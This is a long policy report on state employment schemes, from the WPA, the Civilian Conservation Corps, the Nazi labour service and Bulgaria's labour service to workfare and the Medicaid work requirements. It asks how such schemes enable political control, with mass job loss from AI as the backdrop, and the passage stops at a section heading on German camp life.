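# State employment schemes and political control: lessons for mass job loss from AI

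## What state employment schemes are, and why AI has revived them

A state employment scheme is a programme in which government provides or pays for work, either because people lack jobs or because the law obliges them to serve. In the 1930s the United States put millions of unemployed people to work on roads and public buildings, while Germany conscripted young men into a uniformed labour service. In 2006 India began giving rural households a legal right to paid work. The idea has returned because some economists and technology executives fear mass displacement, in which automation puts more people out of work than ordinary hiring can absorb. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants government to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services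 rather than rely on cash payments.

A government that ran such a scheme on a large scale would employ people who had few other employers to turn to. Its power to control them depends heavily on how officials design the scheme: what a person loses by refusing, whether service is compulsory, who picks the workers, whether the law guarantees a place, what the work pays and who profits from it, and how freely participants may speak and organise.

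### Four kinds of scheme

Work relief gives needy unemployed people temporary public jobs instead of cash aid. The standard example is the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a New Deal agency whose projects ranged from two miles of farm road in Texas to LaGuardia Airport in New York. Somebody had to judge which applicants were needy enough for a place, and local politicians could trade favourable judgements for political support.

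Compulsory labour service is a legal duty, usually on the young, to work for the state for a fixed period. A government may introduce it because of unemployment, but people who already have jobs must serve too. Under workfare, the authorities cut or stop people's benefits if they do not do assigned work or report enough activity. A job guarantee is a standing public offer of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one.

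Real schemes mix these features. Hungary's public works programme offers temporary public jobs, as work relief does, but a jobseeker who turns one down can lose benefits, as under workfare. Only some job guarantees are entitlements, which are benefits or jobs that the law obliges the state to give to everyone who qualifies and asks. India's 2005 act created an entitlement, but the guarantee in Marienthal, an Austrian factory settlement, depended on a pilot project's budget.

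| Scheme | Dates | Peak size | Voluntary? | Pay | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works Progress Administration, United States | 1935 to 1942, with final closure in 1943 | 2.6 million cases a month (1938 average) | Yes, though the alternative was often meagre local relief | Monthly "security wage" that varied by region and skill | Federal agency, with state and local sponsors |
| Civilian Conservation Corps, United States | 1933 to 1942 | About 500,000 (1935) | Yes | $30 a month plus board, most of it sent home to the family | Federal departments; the Army ran the camps |
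| Reich Labour Service, Germany | 1935 to 1945 in compulsory form | Roughly 300,000 at a time before the war | No; six months for young men, and for young women from 1939 | 25 pfennigs a day plus board | National service under Nazi leadership |
| Public works, Hungary | From 2011 | About 220,000 (2016 average) | Formally yes; refusal could cost a jobseeker benefit | Special wage below the national minimum | Interior Ministry, mostly through municipalities |
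| Rural employment guarantee, India | From 2006; Parliament passed a replacement in December 2025 | About 75 million households (2020–21) | Yes | Daily wage that the central government set for each state | Village councils and state governments, mostly with central money |
| Marienthal job guarantee, Austria | 2020 to 2024 | About 110 people over the whole pilot | Yes | Wages under collective agreements | Public Employment Service of Lower Austria |

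The WPA and Indian figures measure different things. The WPA figure is a yearly average of monthly caseloads, in which a case is roughly a family. It is the highest in the series that Wallis, Fishback and Kantor (2006) reprint in *Politics, Relief, and Reform*. The Indian figure counts every household that worked at any time in the year. Yearly averages also obscure short peaks. The Civil Works Administration, a forerunner of the WPA, had 4.3 million cases in January 1934, two months after it opened, and the federal government closed it that March.

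### Autonomy and political control

Autonomy is a participant's ability to refuse, leave, complain, organise, speak and vote without losing their livelihood. Researchers can look for evidence of each. They can look at what income remained to people who turned down a place, how many participants left and what they left for, and what happened to those who complained, joined a union or handed out leaflets against the mayor. They can also look at whether a foreman could find out how his crew had voted.

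Political control means officials or parties using a scheme to obtain votes, obedience, silence or credit. Signs of it can include more places on the scheme before an election, supervisors collecting party contributions, or money distributed according to votes rather than unemployment. Wallis and colleagues describe a test for the last of these in the New Deal. If a state's unemployment made no difference to the relief money it received, but Franklin Roosevelt's margin of victory there did, that would be evidence that the president was using relief for political gain. At the state and city levels, they note, governors occasionally required administrative staff to contribute to political parties, and critics often accused city political machines of choosing relief recipients by party or requiring them to vote for machine candidates.

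They distinguish all this from ordinary fraud, such as padded timesheets, overbilling by suppliers, or relief crews improving land for private owners. The distinction matters here because fraud takes money from taxpayers but doesn't necessarily restrict participants' freedom.

A politician can gain from a scheme that also gives its participants more autonomy. According to Wallis and colleagues, Roosevelt gained the gratitude of millions of families through relief but stood to lose badly if voters came to see it as corrupt. He therefore had a motive to restrain local politicians who wanted to exploit it, which could make participants freer of their mayor. People can also lose autonomy without any party gaining votes, as when a strict benefit office takes away their ability to refuse work.

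State employment schemes are linked to political control through fallback income, which is what a person can live on after refusing or losing a place in the scheme. Sanctions, which are benefit cuts for refusing or failing a work requirement, reduce it. As fallback income falls, officials gain leverage, which is the most they can demand of a participant before the participant would rather risk losing the place. Leverage is of little use without discretion, which is the freedom to decide who gets a place, money or a penalty without a binding rule. Wallis and colleagues treat discretion as the precondition of corruption. A caseworker who can set each family's monthly benefit has far more room for abuse than one who pays a fixed amount. Officials with both leverage and discretion can practise clientelism, which is the exchange of jobs or benefits for political support, backed by the threat of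 withdrawal.

Binding rules are the obvious remedy for political control of relief, but Wallis and colleagues doubt that it is often possible to remove all discretion from a relief system. In the New Deal, the practical question was whether Washington, the states or city governments would hold that discretion.

### When work counts as forced

International law draws its own line between an unattractive job and a forced one. The International Labour Organisation's *Convention concerning forced or compulsory labour* (1930) applies to all work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily". Both conditions must hold. The convention then exempts five kinds of work:

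- compulsory military service, if the work is purely military;
- the normal civic obligations of citizens in a fully self-governing country;
- labour that follows from a conviction in court, if a public authority supervises it and does not hire the prisoner out to private parties;
- work in an emergency such as war, fire, flood, famine, earthquake or epidemic;
- minor communal services, if the community or its representatives have a say in whether they are necessary.

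Compulsory labour service fits this list of exemptions badly. Draining land and building roads is not purely military work, so a government would have to present it as a normal civic obligation or plead an emergency. The emergency exemption ends with a general phrase covering any circumstance that would endanger the existence or well-being of all or part of the population, and a government might try to apply it to mass job loss. But the examples before that phrase are all physical dangers, which a gradual loss of office jobs does not much resemble.

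The convention does not define "penalty", so it is unclear whether losing a benefit counts as one. If it does, some workfare is forced labour. The opposing view, that the benefit is only an offer with conditions attached and so no workfare is forced labour, becomes harder to hold the less a person has to live on after refusing the work.

The convention also allowed forced labour to continue for a transitional period, for public purposes only. Its provisions on chiefs, porters and dependent territories show that the drafters had colonial rule in mind. A protocol of 2014 deleted these transitional provisions. The rules barred compulsion for the benefit of private companies, limited service to sixty days in any twelve months, and required cash wages no lower than the local rate for similar work. Authorities also had to try to find volunteers at normal wages before they compelled anyone. Germany's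 labour service, which lasted six months and paid 25 pfennigs a day, would have failed to meet the requirements on both length and pay.

### The American labour market in late 2026

The headline figures show little sign of a crisis. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and that unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force. One economist it quotes reads the data as full employment, and another sees a "low hire, low fire" standstill. White-collar employment is weaker. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend of 2005 to 2019 would predict. According to Irwin and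 Brown, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap more to people whom employers never hired than to layoffs, and cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of it. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the partners of RAISE US. Companies like these have reasons both to play down job losses and to play up what their products can do.

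Researchers disagree about how much AI has affected employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people there take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The Yale Budget Lab saw no clear employment signal in October, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on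 Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market, as reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the initial employment of the most exposed new graduates 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Some of these results are compatible, because a graduate who takes a worse job in another sector lowers average earnings but does not count as unemployed.

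Informed people disagree about how likely mass displacement is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The economist Guy Berger, in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, by which Berger means something like 2009 to 2013 or worse, for longer. But Berger expects painful shifts between roles and industries over years and probably decades.

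One reason to study the schemes before anyone knows who is right is that governments have built them quickly. In 1933, when American unemployment reached 25 per cent, the new federal relief programme distributed 4 per cent of national output to a quarter of the country's families. Wallis and colleagues observe that sensible rules were extremely hard to devise in that rush, so what mattered most was who had discretion over the relief.

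### How far the past can be a guide

The historical cases are few and differ in many ways at once. The Civilian Conservation Corps and the German labour service both sent young men to camps for outdoor work in the 1930s, but the American scheme was voluntary in a democracy and the German one was compulsory in a dictatorship. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of Nazi rule.

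Comparisons within one country give better evidence on discretion than any comparison between Germany and the United States. Wallis and colleagues compare the WPA with its predecessor, the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, whose grants legally became state property. Roosevelt was president throughout and Harry Hopkins ran both agencies, but under the WPA federal officials could approve or reject individual projects. The two agencies distributed money within states in significantly different ways, although the economy and the mood of Congress had also changed between the two programmes.

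The Marienthal pilot has a different weakness. It had about 110 participants and took place in a rich democracy with unemployment insurance, so it can show a good deal about the people who took part but not what a governing party would do with a million such jobs.

Many of the records come from people with an interest in how the schemes were seen. Wallis and colleagues take their examples of fraud in the WPA from a 1943 report by the agency's own Division of Investigation, which had good reason to present itself as vigilant, just as critics of the New Deal had good reason to portray relief payments as vote-buying. A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret. Wallis and colleagues take the near absence of complaints about party favouritism in later welfare payments as evidence that the New Deal's reforms worked. That is a fair inference in a country with a free press, courts and contested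 elections. But in a dictatorship, or in a village where the mayor hands out the only jobs, people may have kept quiet out of fear, so historians can learn very little from a low count of complaints.

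## What it costs to refuse: fallback income and benefit sanctions

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how pay, benefits, sanctions and the risk of punishment together determine an official's leverage over a participant.

### A model of leverage

Suppose a place on a scheme pays w a month and the participant would give up e a month to avoid the effort of the work, so the place is worth w − e. Outside the scheme, the participant could claim a benefit b, less any sanction s. An official then demands something, such as a party contribution or silence about unsafe scaffolding, and complying would leave the participant worse off by d. A participant who refuses loses the place with probability p.

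Giving in leaves the participant with w − e − d. Refusing leaves w − e if the official does nothing and b − s if the official carries out the threat, which averages out at (1 − p)(w − e) + p(b − s). Giving in is therefore the better choice as long as

d ≤ p(w − e − b + s).

The right-hand side is the official's leverage, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the loss. If the place is worth less than the fallback, the expression is negative and the participant can leave.

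| Situation | Value of the place (w − e) | Benefit (b) | Sanction (s) | Chance of losing the place (p) | Most the official can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benefit to fall back on, punishment uncertain | 800 | 500 | 0 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Full benefit to fall back on, punishment certain | 800 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 300 |
| Refusal costs the whole benefit, punishment uncertain | 800 | 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 400 |
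| Refusal costs the whole benefit, punishment certain | 800 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 800 |
| Better-paid place, full benefit, punishment uncertain | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Cash grant that an official can stop at will, no other income | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 500 |

When someone who refuses is certain to lose both the place and the whole benefit, the official can demand up to 800, the full value of the place. Hungary's public works have the same structure, since jobseekers who turn down a place can lose their benefit.

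Higher pay also increases leverage, because the participant has more to lose. If the value of the place rises from 800 to 1,000, the limit rises from 150 to 250, and the chance of punishment would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.3 to bring it back to 150. A generous job guarantee therefore needs stronger protection against dismissal than a less generous one. Replacing jobs with cash does not solve the problem by itself, because an official who can stop a grant at will has more leverage over someone with no other income than a foreman has over a worker who can fall back on a full benefit. In either case, an entitlement protects the recipient by pushing the chance of punishment towards zero.

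To carry out a threat, an official must learn of the refusal, have the power to remove the participant, and have the removal upheld if the participant appeals. A secret ballot lowers p for demands about voting but not for demands about attending rallies. The model assumes that people care only about average outcomes, so it probably understates leverage over the poorest. Someone with no savings and children to feed will fear a small chance of losing everything more than the formula implies.

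Under workfare, the official's main demand is the work itself. A claimant who accepts receives benefit b plus any top-up t, while one who refuses receives b − s, where s is the sanction. If e is the amount of money that would just make up for the effort of the work, the claimant is better off accepting when e is less than t + s. A larger sanction therefore leads people to accept more unpleasant or pointless work.

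### Assignment, proof, sanction and appeal in Britain

Workfare usually begins when a benefit office assigns a claimant to an activity. The claimant must then prove that they did it. If the proof falls short, the office can impose a sanction, which the claimant can appeal. British regulations of 2011 followed this sequence, and two claimants, Caitlin Reilly and Jamieson Wilson, challenged them in a case that reached the Supreme Court. The court's judgment, *R (Reilly) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (Neuberger and Toulson, 2013), describes what happened to each of them.

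Reilly was claiming Jobseeker's Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, and volunteering at a museum in the hope of a career there. In October 2011 an adviser told her that she had to join a "sector-based work academy", which consisted of a week's training, two weeks of unpaid work at the discount chain Poundland, and another week's training. In fact, claimants could decline a place, although anyone who accepted one had to finish it. Reilly said she would have declined if she had known.

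Wilson, a former lorry driver out of work since 2008, faced a scheme that really was compulsory. The Community Action Programme required him to work unpaid for 30 hours a week, for 26 weeks, with an organisation that renovated used furniture for people in need. Jobseeker's Allowance for a single adult was then £67.50 a week, equivalent to £2.25 an hour for this work, against a minimum wage of £6.08. A private contractor, Ingeus, set the tasks and checked attendance. The official letter told Wilson to "complete any activities that Ingeus asks you to do". When he asked the jobcentre for details, the adviser could not give any because Ingeus had not yet decided them.

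Wilson refused, saying he was not prepared to work for nothing. The office stopped his allowance for two weeks, the standard penalty for a first failure. After he missed two job-search sessions with Ingeus, he lost six months' allowance to further sanctions. The regulations allowed a claimant to show good cause before a sanction and to appeal to a tribunal after one. The judges thought the appeal might be "small comfort" to a person whose income had already stopped. In the model, a right of appeal lowers p much less when the money stops before the hearing.

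The court found the 2011 regulations invalid because Parliament had required them to describe each scheme, and they added nothing to the wording of the Act. The court also held that Wilson's letter was defective because it gave him no idea of the likely tasks, hours or place of work. More broadly, it held that fairness entitles claimants to enough information to argue their case before an official decides.

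The government had already protected itself against that outcome. In March 2013, seven months before the judgment, Parliament rushed through an Act that retrospectively validated the regulations, the notices and the sanctions. Judges later declared the Act incompatible with the right to a fair trial for claimants who had already brought appeals. But most people whose allowance the jobcentre had stopped got no money back, even though the rules had been invalid. According to Full Fact's *Supreme Court rules on government's work experience schemes* (2013), both sides claimed victory after the Supreme Court judgment.

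### When a benefit condition becomes forced labour

The government won on forced labour. Reilly argued that working at Poundland under threat of losing her allowance was forced labour under Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Neuberger and Toulson rejected the argument because exploitation is central to forced labour, and a work condition attached to a benefit for people seeking work "comes nowhere close". They relied on three Dutch cases in which a building worker, a scientist and a philosopher had each refused work they thought unsuitable. All three cases had failed at the European Court of Human Rights, which held in the philosopher's case that a state with a social security system is fully entitled to set conditions for it.

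The judges added that it made no difference whether the work was likely to improve Reilly's prospects. Claimants therefore have little protection against useless placements, because a condition can pass the test on its stated purpose even if it doesn't achieve that purpose. The protection Reilly and Wilson did obtain came from administrative law, which a government with a parliamentary majority can rewrite.

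The International Labour Organisation (ILO) instead draws the line according to how people qualified for a benefit. Its 1930 convention leaves "penalty" undefined, but its Committee of Experts, which reviews how governments apply ILO conventions, accepts that losing a right or privilege can be one. In the ILO's *Eradication of forced labour* (2007), the committee says that if a state pays an allowance on purely social grounds, requiring some work in return is not in itself forced labour. If people have earned the benefit through previous work or insurance contributions, a new requirement to work for it is compulsory labour under threat of losing a benefit they are already entitled to. The committee accepts that governments may require claimants to be available for work, but not to take work that is not "suitable employment".

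A 1981 decree in Chile crossed this line. Under it, unemployed people who refused work assigned by the municipality could lose benefit even if they had paid contributions for a year. The government replied that municipalities had never applied the relevant sections. In an Irish case, however, the experts found no breach where claimants had to accept low-paid, unsuitable jobs because suitable ones were scarce for general economic reasons.

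The experts' test would probably not have helped Wilson, because the contributory form of Jobseeker's Allowance ran out after six months and he had been claiming since 2009. In a long slump, many people would likewise start on insurance that the ILO standard protects and then, as their claims ran out, move to social allowances, for which governments may require work. The Irish case suggests that a shortage of suitable jobs would not strengthen claimants' position.

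### Germany's limit on sanctions

German courts have focused on the size of the sanction. From 2005 job centres could assign long-term unemployed people to "one-euro jobs". Participants stayed on benefit and received an allowance of roughly one to two euros an hour, but had no employment contract. The work had to be in the public interest, harmless to ordinary firms, and of a kind that would not otherwise have been done. Refusing a place was a breach of duty. A first breach cut the standard rate, the monthly sum for food, clothing and other living costs, by 30 per cent. A second within a year cut it by 60 per cent, and a third stopped the whole benefit, including rent.

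In November 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a man who had turned down a warehouse job and then a trial placement. The court held that the constitution's protection of human dignity guarantees a minimum standard of living, which people do not forfeit by behaving badly. The legislature may still require claimants to help end their own need and may enforce that duty. But the court accepted only the 30 per cent cut, provided that offices could waive it in cases of hardship and end it once the claimant cooperated. It struck down the larger cuts, partly because the government had little evidence that they worked.

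In the model, a larger sanction makes people willing to accept much worse work. The standard rate for a single adult is 563 euros a month, and someone who works 100 hours a month in a one-euro job at 1.50 euros an hour gains 150 euros. If refusing costs 30 per cent of the standard rate, or 169 euros, accepting makes sense as long as the effort feels like a loss of less than 319 euros. If refusing costs the entire standard rate, that limit rises to 713 euros.

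The court held that complete withdrawal of benefits can be justified only when a claimant refuses, without good reason, an actual job offer that would pay enough to live on. A one-euro job does not pay that much, so it does not fit the exception.

A 2023 reform introduced smaller benefit cuts, in steps of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, but in 2024 the government allowed job centres to withdraw the whole standard rate for up to two months from people who repeatedly refused work. The bill that Friedrich Merz's cabinet approved in December 2025, intended to take effect in July 2026, makes 30 per cent the immediate penalty for a breach of duty. It also drops the requirement of an earlier breach before full withdrawal for refusing a job, and allows full withdrawal, eventually including housing costs, from people who repeatedly miss appointments. The clause on missed appointments is the hardest to reconcile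 with the 2019 ruling, because someone who misses a meeting has not turned down an income. The government argues that people who never turn up have shown that they do not need the help. That may be true of some, but it is a poor description of claimants with depression or no fixed address.

### Losing a benefit over paperwork: Arkansas and Nebraska

Under American work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, recipients have to prove that they are already working, studying or volunteering. The requirements don't assign work, so people can lose the benefit without having refused a job.

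In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to enforce such a rule. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours of activity a month, at first only through a website, and anyone who failed to do so in three months of a calendar year lost Medicaid coverage until the next year. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults by telephone before and after the change, comparing Arkansans in the target age group with other Arkansans and with people in three nearby states. The uninsured share of the target group rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, and employment did not improve relative to the comparison groups. More than 95 per cent of people subject to the rule either already met it or should have been exempt, and a third had heard nothing about it.

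In a second paper, published in 2020, Sommers and colleagues found that most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court's order. They still found no gain in employment over 18 months. Half of those who had lost coverage reported serious trouble with medical debt. The study could have missed a small effect on jobs, because telephone surveys have low response rates and the policy was in force for less than a year. But a large effect was unlikely, because so few people were able to work and not already working.

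The 2025 tax and spending law brought a similar rule to most of the country. Adults covered under the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, nearly 20 million people, must show 80 hours of activity a month or qualify for an exemption. According to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*, the state first checks its own records. If it cannot confirm that a person complies or is exempt, it must tell them what to supply, and they have 30 days to supply it before they lose coverage.

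Nebraska applied the Medicaid work requirement early, to new applicants from May 2026 and to existing enrollees from July. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who had lost coverage or been refused it by September. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had failed to provide requested information. People had far less trouble where the state could use its own data. Of 2,449 enrollees it renewed for being active enough, 97 per cent qualified by earning at least $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage.

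State officials regard the launch as a success. NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports their figures: 86 per cent of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and 93 per cent of existing enrollees kept their coverage. These figures are compatible with Georgetown's, since most people qualified and most of those who did not were stopped by paperwork. NPR also interviewed Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with newly diagnosed kidney cancer, who cancelled a scan after a hospital said that McCreary's coverage had ended. McCreary recalled a call-centre worker saying that a job was now required. The exemption for people with serious illness is meant for someone in McCreary's position, though one case cannot show how common such errors are.

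A rule like this gives people a reason to work only if working protects them. When people who already work, or are too ill to work, lose coverage over a missing form, people have less reason to comply, and the rule cuts fallback income to no purpose. It may also give private employers more power over workers, because an employer who sets the shifts can determine whether a worker meets the monthly threshold and keeps their health insurance.

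### Where the Medicaid requirements stand

As of December 2026 the law is in force, but its timetable is flexible. The detailed rule published in June by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline for states (CMS, 2026). On 13 November the administration let states wait until July before removing anyone (Galewitz, 2026, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the delay. About a dozen have indicated they will, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), and Iowa, whose requirement was due to start on 1 December, has declined. During the delay states must still check who complies.

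Courts have narrowed the rule but left its main requirement in place. The law exempts people who are "medically frail", but under a test added by CMS, people with a listed condition also had to show that it significantly impaired their ability to meet the requirement. ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) reports that Richard Stearns, a federal judge in Boston, blocked that test on 29 October in a case brought by 25 states and the District of Columbia. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan to repeal the changes to Medicaid in their first 100 hours, but NPR notes that President Trump could veto the repeal.

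The Congressional Budget Office expects the work rules to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). CMS forecasts that enrolment will fall by about 2.3 million in the 2027 fiscal year and by 3.1 to 3.3 million in later years, according to *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The agency assumes that 15 per cent of those subject to the rule will leave, including 6 per cent who leave because of administrative barriers, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). So the government expects to remove many people for reasons unrelated to whether they work.

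The same law tightened work rules for SNAP, the federal grocery benefit. The number of recipients fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a faster drop than forecasters expected. ABC News reports that in Arizona, where the number halved, officials blamed their own difficulty putting the new requirements in place.

### The case for conditions

Supporters of conditions appeal first to reciprocity, arguing that people who pay for benefits out of their wages expect recipients to contribute if they can. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, put it as "a hand up, not a hand out" (ABC News, 2026). Even the judges who found for Reilly and Wilson on the regulations recognised a legitimate public interest in how the state spends the money and in proper steps to help claimants into paid work. Supporters can also argue that if voters will fund a decent benefit only when it comes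 with conditions, abolishing the conditions could leave claimants with a lower benefit.

Polling gives this some support. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in 2025 that about two in three American adults favoured work requirements for Medicaid. Support fell to around a third when interviewers explained that most recipients already work or cannot, and that many could lose coverage over paperwork. Voters apparently want recipients to contribute but do not want to penalise people who already contribute. A state could meet both wishes by relying on its own wage records and asking for documents only as a last resort.

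The best evidence that conditions speed people into jobs comes from unemployment insurance rather than from work-for-benefit schemes. Lalive, van Ours and Zweimüller (2005), in *The Effect of Benefit Sanctions on the Duration of Unemployment*, used Swiss records to separate the effect of being warned of a sanction from the effect of the sanction itself. Both made people leave unemployment sooner, and stricter monitoring shortened unemployment even among people who were never sanctioned. These sanctions were temporary and fell on people who had recently worked, in a country with low unemployment. Also using Swiss data, Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2013), in *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, found that sanctioned people took jobs that paid less and ended sooner, and that the net effect on their income was negative. This is consistent with the model, in which people with a smaller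 fallback accept worse offers.

Compulsory work placements have a weaker record. The British government's early evaluation of Mandatory Work Activity, a four-week unpaid placement, found in 2012 that referral had no effect on the chance of being in work. Researchers at Germany's Institute for Employment Research found small gains from one-euro jobs, mainly among people long out of regular employment and not among participants under 25. Nebraska relied on the same hope of moving people into work when it argued for starting its Medicaid work requirement early. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) quotes the state's Medicaid director, Gonshorowski, describing the rule as a chance to "reach out a hand to our membership". Supporters also count on federal savings of $325 billion over ten years, but much of that comes from people losing insurance,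 so the savings are not evidence that anyone has found a job.

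## Compulsory labour service in Bulgaria and Germany, and the voluntary American alternative

A claimant who refuses work under workfare loses money, but a young man who refuses compulsory labour service breaks the law. In the leverage model, a government that can jail people for refusing can demand almost anything and pay almost nothing, because their fallback is so bad. Bulgaria and Germany both gave themselves that power between the wars, while the United States filled similar camps with volunteers.

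### Bulgaria's substitute for an army

The Treaty of Neuilly, which Bulgaria signed in 1919 after its defeat in the First World War, abolished conscription and limited the army to 20,000 volunteers. Aleksandar Stamboliski, the prime minister and leader of the peasant party, decided to put the young men the army could no longer take to work for the state. His law of June 1920 required a year's labour from men aged 20 and over, and six months' from unmarried women aged 16 and over. Stamboliski mainly wanted to build roads and railways that the bankrupt state could not otherwise afford, and to have the sons of lawyers and merchants dig beside the sons of peasants. Reducing unemployment was a secondary aim.

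Allied officials suspected that the labour companies were a hidden army. Their pressure led the government to amend the law in 1921, cutting men's service to eight months and allowing a limited number of men to pay a fee instead of serving. The fee worked against Stamboliski's purpose, because the families who could afford it were those whose sons were least used to manual labour.

*Bulgaria's Peace Army* (Stancioff, 1932), an article in the British magazine the *Spectator*, describes the service in the early 1930s. Every young man became liable at 18 for eight months in a labour company. All adults also owed up to 21 days a year of "temporary" service, though in practice the authorities usually called up only men, and seldom for more than ten days. The country's 800,000 schoolchildren owed a few days. Recruits had a week of drill, received a grey uniform and swore allegiance to king and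 country. They lived in barracks or tents under strict discipline, could go home on Sundays, and earned no wage. They built railways, mountain roads, schools and churches, drained thousands of acres of swamp, and brought water and electric light to villages. They also grew vegetables, baked bread and made their own shoes, because the service tried to buy nothing that its members could produce.

According to Stancioff, from 1925 the recruits' work was worth more than it cost the state. In 1929–30 the profit was about 200 million leva (£400,000), or roughly £9 for each of the 45,000 young men who reached service age in a year. A government that makes money from unpaid conscripts has a reason to keep conscripting them even when jobs are plentiful.

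Stancioff was the daughter of a former Bulgarian minister in London, and the article promotes the scheme. It rejects any comparison with the *corvée*, the unpaid road work that French peasants owed before the Revolution, and reports that villagers thought former recruits made better husbands for their daughters. It quotes the king and an old man who was pleased that his son's training would cost him nothing, but it quotes no recruits. The article is therefore reasonable evidence of what the service built but poor evidence of how willingly people served.

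In June 1923 Stamboliski's opponents overthrew and killed him, but the governments that followed kept his labour service. The army took it over in the mid-1930s, and the communists later turned it into a corps of construction troops that lasted until 2000. A royal dictatorship and then a one-party state thus used a scheme that a peasant party had introduced to humble the urban middle class.

### How Germany moved from volunteers to conscripts

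During the Depression the Nazis and other parties of the German right called for compulsory labour service, and often cited Bulgaria as an example. Heinrich Brüning's government decided it could not afford to house and feed a whole age group, so it supported a voluntary service instead. An emergency decree of 5 June 1931 allowed the national employment office to subsidise it.

A municipality or drainage board proposed a project that would not otherwise have gone ahead, and a separate body recruited the volunteers and ran the camp. This body could be a church youth group, a trade union, a sports club or the Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' league, so a volunteer who disliked a nationalist camp could at least look for a Catholic or a socialist one. The employment office paid up to two marks a day for each volunteer, normally for no more than 20 weeks. At first only people on unemployment support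 could join. In July 1932 Franz von Papen's government opened the service to almost anyone under 25 and made Friedrich Syrup, the head of the employment office, its national commissioner. By late autumn it had more than 250,000 members.

All of these providers, however, depended on the same office for recognition and money, so Hitler's government could get rid of them without banning them. In the spring of 1933 Konstantin Hierl, a retired colonel who ran the Nazi party's own labour service, became state secretary in the Labour Ministry. Over the following months officials stopped recognising the church, union and republican providers, and Hierl merged the remaining camps, including those of the Stahlhelm, into a single Nazi-led association. By the autumn that association had a monopoly, so volunteers no longer had a choice of camps, although membership was still voluntary in law.

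Hierl wanted compulsory service immediately, but the government postponed it, partly because delegates at the Geneva disarmament conference regarded labour service as military training. In the meantime it used indirect pressure, and from 1934 school leavers had to complete labour service before entering university. In July 1934 Hierl moved the service from the Labour Ministry to the Interior Ministry. In March 1935 Hitler reintroduced military conscription in open breach of the Treaty of Versailles, so he no longer had reason to avoid foreign objections to compulsory labour service. The Reich Labour Service Law followed on 26 June.

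The law made labour service a duty for young Germans of both sexes and required the service to educate them "in the spirit of National Socialism". Men aged 18 to 25 had to serve for six months, and the government extended the obligation to young women when war began in 1939. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, the service was meant to reduce unemployment and make up for a shortage of farm workers, and to continue the ideological and paramilitary training that boys had begun in the Hitler Youth.

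The first aim does not explain the timing. Registered unemployment had fallen from about six million in early 1933 to about two million when the law passed, and it kept falling. Germany had relied on volunteers when jobs were scarcest and turned to conscripts as work became easier to find. According to the party's official account of the 1936 Nuremberg rally, which the German Propaganda Archive reproduces in English as *Labor Service Rally at Nuremberg in 1936*, Hitler mocked "superficial observers" who thought the service existed only to get idle youths off the streets. He said its purpose was "to found a new National Socialist university".

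### Life in a German camp

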